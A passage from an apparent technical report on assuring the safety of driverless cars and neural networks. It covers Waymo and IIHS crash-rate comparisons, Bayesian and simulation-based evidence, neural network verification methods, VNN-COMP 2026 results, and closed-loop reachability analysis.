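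The two rates also use different units. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo figure includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. If the death in the San Francisco crash were counted once for each of the seven vehicles involved, the human rate would be higher too. For ordinary crashes, Waymo reports that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

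With two deaths, the distance needed to pass RAND's test rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million. According to Zipper, Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in automated vehicle safety, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the fleet has not yet driven far enough for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

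### Serious injuries and the human benchmark

Less severe crashes are more common, so the same mileage allows firmer conclusions about them. Waymo publishes the rates in the first three rows below. The crash counts in those rows and the rates for pedestrians are calculated from its other figures.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
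|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Pedestrian injured | 0.03 | 0.34 | 7 | 93 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 58 crashes to 3, even though 3 is a small count. The 95% interval for the first row runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, far below 0.21. The category includes deaths, so the two known fatal crashes are probably among the three. If so, there is plenty of evidence that Waymo's cars are seldom in serious crashes, but hardly any about how often those crashes are fatal.

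The human benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) match the benchmark to Waymo's driving by including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates differ greatly from place to place. The benchmark for serious injuries is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a national average could make the same car look good in one city and bad in the other.

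Because people do not report every crash to the police, Waymo corrects the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

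Other differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but analysts cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The cities also have almost no snow.

These comparisons are with human drivers, a much easier standard than the one in the braking example. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, the fleet has driven for about 18 million hours, so seven crashes that injured pedestrians come to roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The human benchmark is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the limit in the braking example is 10⁻⁸. Some of the seven pedestrians may have walked into the car, but even if the fleet had hit no pedestrians in 18 million hours, we could conclude only that its rate was below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

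### An outside check by insurers' researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with no usable description, which left 736.

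Companies had to report even slight contact, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the crash counts comparable, three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted "maybe" as "yes" to avoid favouring the automated cars. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

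| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The human total weights each city by how far humans drove there, but Waymo's miles were distributed differently. Reweighting the human rates to match Waymo's miles changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

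Austin is the exception, but that result is based on two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. (The institute's own summary, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the Austin difference as 4%, apparently because of rounding.) By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.25. These figures use a different measure and come from a different source, but they suggest that the early result was mostly chance.

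The weakest step is the judgement about which incidents people would report. In 372 of the 736 incidents, a Waymo was driving without a human. If all 372 counted, Waymo's rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, so the favourable result depends entirely on this judgement. But the judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result, since Waymo would reach the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected. As a partial check, Teoh and colleagues found police involvement noted for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable.

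The study is less informative about people outside cars. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher.

### Objections to the comparisons

Some critics object that the data come from Waymo itself. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controlled what it released. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports the further reply that outsiders could use this data to run the comparison themselves, but nobody had. The IIHS study has since partly filled that gap, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage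 figures. No other American company publishes enough mileage data for a similar study.

Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, unlike the average American driver. This is a good reason not to use national averages, but it is a much weaker objection to benchmarks that exclude freeways and follow Waymo's routes. It applies more strongly to the IIHS study, because the urban areas in that study extend well beyond the streets Waymo served. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

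Koopman points out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California. He estimates that a driverless taxi carries half a person on average, while an ordinary taxi carries one and a half, including the driver. He would therefore expect a third of the harm to occupants even if the cars drove no better. Teoh and colleagues confirm that 31 of the 64 Waymos in the crashes they studied were empty, and they accept that this lowers the injury rate. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference. The lack of passengers doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by 82% too.

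The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study compared Waymo's fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower and its injury claims 90% lower, almost as large a difference as with cars of all ages. No equivalent comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

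Professional drivers would be another reasonable benchmark. Miller (2026) quotes and rejects a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Any comparison of one city's taxis with another city's robotaxis has to account for differences between the cities' streets, since the human serious-injury rate varies fourfold just between Phoenix and San Francisco.

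Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the statistics leave out how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but that doesn't show how often the cars needed help. The crash rate is still valid as a measure of the software and its remote staff together, though it may not hold if a growing fleet has fewer staff per car.

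### Adding evidence from before the road

The rule of three ignores what engineers knew before the first trial. A Bayesian analysis uses that knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities as trials come in. But nobody can honestly supply a full set of starting probabilities for rates around one in a million, and a set that looks neutral may contain optimistic assumptions that its author never noticed.

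In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief. Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues applied the method to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

In the braking example, suppose the design, the proofs and the earlier tests make an assessor 90% confident that the car fails in no more than one emergency in 10 million (10⁻⁷). The assessor wants 95% confidence that it meets the budget of one in a million (10⁻⁶). In the least favourable case, the 90% probability is all at exactly 10⁻⁷, the highest failure rate consistent with the assessor's belief. The other 10% is just above 10⁻⁶, because a car that narrowly exceeds the budget is the hardest to distinguish from one that meets it.

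The odds that the car is good start at 90 to 10, or 9, and must reach 95 to 5, or 19. Each emergency without a failure multiplies them by (1 − 10⁻⁷)/(1 − 10⁻⁶), which is about 1 + 9 × 10⁻⁷. The number needed is therefore

n = ln(19/9) / (9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 830,000

That is 83 million hours of driving instead of 300 million. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Starting confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁷ or less | Failure-free emergencies needed |
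|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 95% | None |

The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road evidence, while one who starts at 50% does slightly worse than with the rule of three. The starting figure therefore needs justification, perhaps from how often similar judgements about earlier systems proved right. For a new kind of learned system, there may be few earlier systems to go by.

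### Simulating rare events more often

Engineers can run more trials in simulation, but ordinary random simulation is slow at finding rare failures. If a car fails once in a million emergencies, engineers need to simulate about 100 million emergencies to see 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the car fails only when two independent conditions coincide. The pedestrian's coat matches the background in one emergency in 1,000, and low sun shines into the camera in one in 100. When both happen, the car fails one time in ten. The true failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. An engineer who knows how common the conditions are, but not how often the car fails in them, could proceed as follows:

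1. Run 10,000 simulations, with each condition present in a random half of them. Both are present in about 2,500 runs, of which about 250 fail.
2. Give each failure a weight equal to the real probability of its conditions divided by their simulated probability. Here that is (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 250 × 0.00004 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The answer is accurate to about 6%. Ordinary simulation would need some 250 million runs to produce as many failures.

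Practical versions must find the dangerous conditions automatically. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues in Liu's group at Michigan trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously at critical moments. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate is only as accurate as the real probabilities used in the second step. If coats match the background in one emergency in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and extra runs will not correct the error. The method can also miss failures that nobody thought to make more common. Suppose the car also fails in one in 100,000 emergencies that involve neither condition. The real failure rate is then about eleven times the budget. But only 2,500 of the 10,000 runs have neither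 condition, so there is a 97.5% chance that none of them reveals this failure and the estimate stays at 10⁻⁶. With any sampling method, the simulated car's failures may also differ from the real car's.

### Where an average is not enough

A crash rate measured in five cities may not hold in a sixth. In Atlanta, the newest city in Waymo's comparison, the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash. At the human rate, about two would be expected, with a 15% chance of none. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than Atlanta's drivers. Injury crashes in general are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, and Waymo's rate for those was 87% lower than the benchmark. Either way, the cars must drive millions of miles among the city's people to produce the evidence.

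A good average can also hide a situation that the car always gets wrong. Suppose some arrangement of road and people comes up once in 100 million miles, and the car seriously injures someone every time. This would add 0.01 per million miles to Waymo's serious-injury rate, roughly doubling it, but the rate would still be about 90% below the human benchmark.

Some dangerous behaviour does not show up in a crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which affects the injury statistics only if a car hits a child. Koopman expects the public to keep judging robotaxis incident by incident for this sort of reason, though he doubts that this is best on purely utilitarian grounds. Defenders of the statistics can fairly answer that focusing on striking incidents would keep a safer driver off the road, but engineers still have to fix the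 school-bus problem, whatever the overall crash rate is.

Finding out why a failure happened requires reading the individual reports. Understanding AI went through 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 a vehicle or cyclist hit it in some other way. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The crash does not count towards Waymo's crash rate under the company's rules for matching police data, because neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

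## Proving properties of a neural network

A proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody would think to test, whereas road tests and simulations only sample the situations a car can meet.

### Inputs, outputs and counterexamples

Let f be the function that the network computes. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the task is to show that

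f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or run out of time.

Since nobody can write a full specification of "pedestrian", researchers mostly prove a narrower property called local robustness. They start from one picture that the network labels correctly. The set X contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε, and the set Y contains every output that gives the correct label the highest score. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 1/255 of that range lets each value change by at most one step, which nobody would notice.

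Researchers study such small changes because of adversarial examples. An attack program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. It moves the value slightly in that direction and repeats, keeping each value within ε of the original. These small changes can add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture by +0.1 or −0.1 and sums the results. If every value moves by 1/255 in the worst direction, the sum changes by 3,072 × 0.1/255 ≈ 1.2, which may be enough to change the label. If each value moves by the same amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.02.

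Random tests are therefore very unlikely to find adversarial examples, and an attack that fails doesn't prove that none exists.

Some properties have a direct physical meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or one of several turns. One property is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and another is that it is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Here X is a whole range of flight situations, whereas local robustness covers only the surroundings of one example.

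### Bounds on the output

The quickest method is to push intervals through the network. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input. For each unit, it multiplies the bounds on its inputs by the weights, swapping the two bounds where a weight is negative, and sums the lower and upper bounds separately. It then applies the unit's rule to both sums. The usual rule, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), sets negative sums to zero. If the final interval lies inside Y, the property holds.

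A tiny network shows what can go wrong. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical units, and it subtracts one unit's output from the other's:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The difference between the two units is always 0. But interval bounds only place each unit in [0, 1], so they allow the difference to be anything in [−1, 1]. The method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. In a real network, each unit combines many others that depend on the same pixels, so the bounds can become looser with every layer.

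Linear relaxation keeps part of the correlation by bounding each unit with straight lines in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The highest possible y is therefore the upper line minus the lower one:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = ½, the x cancels and leaves y ≤ ½. The same argument from below gives y ≥ −½. The choice of α matters, since α = 0 would give [−1, 1] again. Several leading verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

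### Splitting into cases

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. In either case its output is an exact linear expression, so a verifier can split the problem and follow the expressions:

- If x ≥ 0, both units output x, and y = x − x = 0.
- If x ≤ 0, both units output 0, and y = 0 − 0 = 0.

This gives exactly 0. Splitting without the expressions would not be enough, because plain intervals on the first half still give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

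| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Splitting at zero and tracking expressions | Exactly 0 |

Proof is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. The two units in this example have 2² = 4 combinations of active and inactive, although the two mixed combinations are possible only at x = 0. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

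Branch and bound avoids most of these cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose:

1. Compute quick bounds on the output, for example by linear relaxation.
2. If they lie inside Y, this part of the problem is finished.
3. If not, try to find a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. Otherwise split this part in two, by fixing one unit as active or inactive or by halving the range of an input, and repeat the procedure on each half.

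The number of splits needed depends on the property. In the tiny network, linear relaxation proves y ≤ 0.6 without splitting, but proving y ≤ 0.1 takes one split. A unit never needs splitting if the bounds already show that it is always active or always inactive.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues instead started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Engineers give the solver the network's equations and a statement that the property fails. If no values satisfy all of these, the property holds.

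A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. It allows the two to disagree for a while and repairs the disagreements as it goes. Suppose the solver looks for a case where y ≥ 0.1 in the tiny network, whose units output a and b:

1. It ignores the ReLUs at first and tries x = 0, a = 0.1 and b = 0, so y = 0.1.
2. The first unit is wrong, because ReLU(0) is not 0.1. Raising x to 0.1 repairs it.
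3. Now the second unit is wrong, because ReLU(0.1) is not 0. Raising b to 0.1 repairs it, but y falls to 0.
4. More repairs of this kind would go round in circles, so the solver splits on the first unit. If x ≥ 0, both units are active and y = 0. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0, and y = −b cannot be positive.

Both cases contradict y ≥ 0.1, so y is always below 0.1. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the same solver to handle image networks, likewise notes that many problems need no splits, although some may be needed to guarantee that the search ends. Dedicated tools before Katz and colleagues' solver had handled only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

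A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Intervals and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, since their bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. Reluplex is complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it can keep splitting units and solves the remaining linear problems exactly.

### Why the exact problem is hard

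Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, at least when linear inequalities define X and Y. A problem is in NP if, with the right hint, one can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the hint is whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Fixing these states leaves a linear problem, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

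The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. In 3SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

With three zeros this gives 1 − 1 = 0, and with at least one 1 it gives 1 − 0 = 1. Another unit adds up the clause values, and further ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

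Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. For example, they did not show that a counterexample can always be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so simplifying the architecture does not in general make it easy. But hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers may still be fast on the networks engineers build.

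### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on practical speed comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

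| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with a similar mix of methods. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

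The ACAS Xu problems are now easy to solve. In the original work they took between seconds and days, and sometimes the run did not finish. Three tools have since solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

The overall share of 93.8% flatters the field somewhat. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences and have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Without it, the winner solved 90.9%. Results for some of the other benchmarks vary widely:

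| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

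The largest network, VGG-16, was not the hardest to verify, since some of its instances changed only a single pixel, which leaves most units with a fixed state. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed instances that a simple method could already prove. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the choice of instances, and they don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own problem.

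α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the traffic-sign instances, and all 36 had counterexamples. In 2025 and 2026, no tool proved any of these networks robust around any test picture.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, solving 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95.4%), according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks. The lower share in 2026 comes from the eight benchmarks new to the main track, where α,β-CROWN solved 82.7% of instances. On the 16 benchmarks common to both years, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%, although many of the individual instances differed. Progress was clearest on CIFAR-100, where its share rose from 64.5% to 80.0%, while its share on the vision transformers hardly changed.

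Manufacturers seldom publish details of the networks in their cars, but given the result for VGG-16, those networks probably differ from these mainly in the size of the pictures they process, not in the number of parameters. The competition's object detection benchmark uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller core, and its pictures measure 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, over 200 times as many. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace comes close to that, with 1.2 million, but it has only six instances and all of them had counterexamples, so it provides no evidence that verifiers can prove a true property at that size.

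### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong result. Of the 1,135 wrong results, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Such a bug is fairly harmless, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that it doesn't work. A false proof is much worse, because there is no equally simple way to check it.

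The competition includes tests for false proofs. One benchmark uses networks built from 3SAT puzzles with known answers, much as in the hardness proof, and another contains counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Where a benchmark has few known counterexamples, a false proof can easily go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while the winner reported 123. It is unclear whether this is a breakthrough, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks.

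Engineers can run a second verifier, but the two verifiers' agreement is weaker evidence if they share code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, uses the same library for computing bounds as α,β-CROWN. A better safeguard would be a verifier that writes out its proof step by step, so that a small independent program could check it. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

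Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that the running network lacks, because most verifiers model the network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps only about seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A different chip or software library may add up a network's products in a different order, and so produce slightly different scores.

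Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a malicious supplier could build one. For ordinary networks, engineers can require the correct label's score to exceed every other label's by more than any plausible rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends a more thorough remedy, which is to model the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or to use quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

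Rounding caused unintended problems in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They counted 62 wrong results in 2025 when they checked counterexamples exactly. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth raised the count to 495, because more counterexamples passed and contradicted more of the claimed proofs. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples the network's outputs and doesn't claim to prove anything rigorously. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but cannot refute another tool's proof.

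### Fog, camera movement and other physical changes

Suppose the proof is right and the arithmetic matches. Local robustness still says very little about the road, because the next picture from the camera will almost certainly lie outside every set X that anyone has checked. Fog shows how far outside. A simple formula for fog mixes each pixel with grey:

new value = (1 − t) × old value + t × 200

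Here t is the density of the fog, from 0 to 1. At t = 0.2, a pixel on a dark coat changes from 30 to 64. That is a change of 34 steps, and a proof at ε = 1/255 allows only one. Raising ε to 34 steps would not help much, because X would then include pictures in which every pixel changes independently by up to 34 steps, and some of those might hide the pedestrian from anyone.

Researchers who defend verification reply that X need not consist of pixel noise. With the fog formula in front of the network, the only input is the fog density t, so the verifier handles one variable instead of thousands. It can then try to prove that the network recognises the pedestrian for every t from 0 to 0.2. The proof applies to real fog only to the extent that the formula describes it accurately. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic formula would need the distance to whatever each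 pixel shows.

Several competition benchmarks work like this, and verifiers did well on them:

- In one, a generative network slants handwritten digits and a second network must still read them. Six tools solved all 72 instances.
- In another, a generative network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.
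- A third uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from generated camera images. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, with 59 proofs.

Such proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, which may not include images of a wet runway or the aircraft's own shadow. They shift part of the burden from the verifier to whoever must show that the generator is realistic.

The changes can also be too small to matter. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly indoors, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. But typical movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, while the car in the braking example travels 1.4 m between pictures. The benchmark also simplifies the movement by giving each pixel its own lowest and highest value. This loses correlations between pixels, as intervals do, because X includes pictures that mix pixels from different camera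 positions.

These proofs don't help with an unfamiliar object. They work only for changes that a formula or generator can produce, as do the requirements that Hu and colleagues based on human eyesight. A proof about fog, for example, applies only to the pedestrians in the original pictures.

### Training for verifiability

Engineers can also use certified training to make the network easier to verify. Ordinary training measures the error on each unaltered picture. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's output for all pictures within ε of that one, measures the error for the worst output the bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, which keeps the bounds tight.

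Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained in this way, each tested on 10,000 pictures. A picture is "certified" if the network labels it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no change within ε alters the label. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture.

| Pictures and ε | Labelled correctly | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
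| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and these networks were among the best of their kind. Making a network robust to larger changes makes it much less accurate, as the two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design show. The wider network labels more pictures correctly, but the verifier leaves more than twice as many undecided.

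The network may still label an uncertified picture correctly in use, since changing the label may take a very particular pattern of noise. But a network that mislabels one clear picture in six is far too unreliable for the braking example, however many of its other answers come with a proof. Today's verifiers suit the ACAS Xu networks much better, because those networks take five physical quantities as input and the properties cover whole ranges of them.

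## Proving that the whole system stays safe

Verifiers check properties of the advice that an ACAS Xu network gives for a single input. Proving these properties doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the networks advise next.

### Collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed all 45 networks together with equations for the aircraft's motion. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

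Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which leaves a finite number of network inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. The method then works backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of the system's range. It found one in less than a minute. When they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

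Random simulation would have made the prototype look much safer. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 17 collisions, and when the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07. Bak and Tran could prove safety across all intruder speeds only when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second they found another collision.

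### The loop and its reachable sets

A system with learned components repeats the same cycle many times a second. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe it with three functions:

- Perception turns the true state x and the surroundings e, such as fog or low sun, into an estimate: y = h(x, e)
- The controller turns the estimate into a command: u = g(y)
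- The dynamics turn the state and the command into the next state: x_next = f(x, u)

Together these give x_next = f(x, g(h(x, e))). Either h or g may be learned, or both. A perception error changes the command, which changes where the car goes and therefore what its camera records next.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and steers back at a rate equal to its estimated offset. If w is the perception error, then

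dx/dt = −(x + w)

The car starts within 0.8 m of the centre, the error is never more than 0.5 m, and the car leaves its lane at 1.5 m.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after each step, and checks whether any of these sets includes an unsafe state. With steps of 0.1 s, the equation becomes

x_next = x − 0.1(x + w) = 0.9x − 0.1w

After one step the offset is at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 m, and after two it is at most 0.743 m. The bound keeps shrinking towards 0.5 m, so the car stays in its lane.

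A cruder analysis that treats the two x's in x − 0.1(x + w) as unrelated gives a false alarm, because its bound grows to 0.93 m after one step and 1.59 m after five. Interval analysis loses the same kind of information inside a network, but in a loop the error accumulates because each step starts from the previous step's overly large set. Tools therefore use shapes that capture how quantities depend on one another, or split the starting set into small boxes and analyse each separately.

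### Barrier certificates

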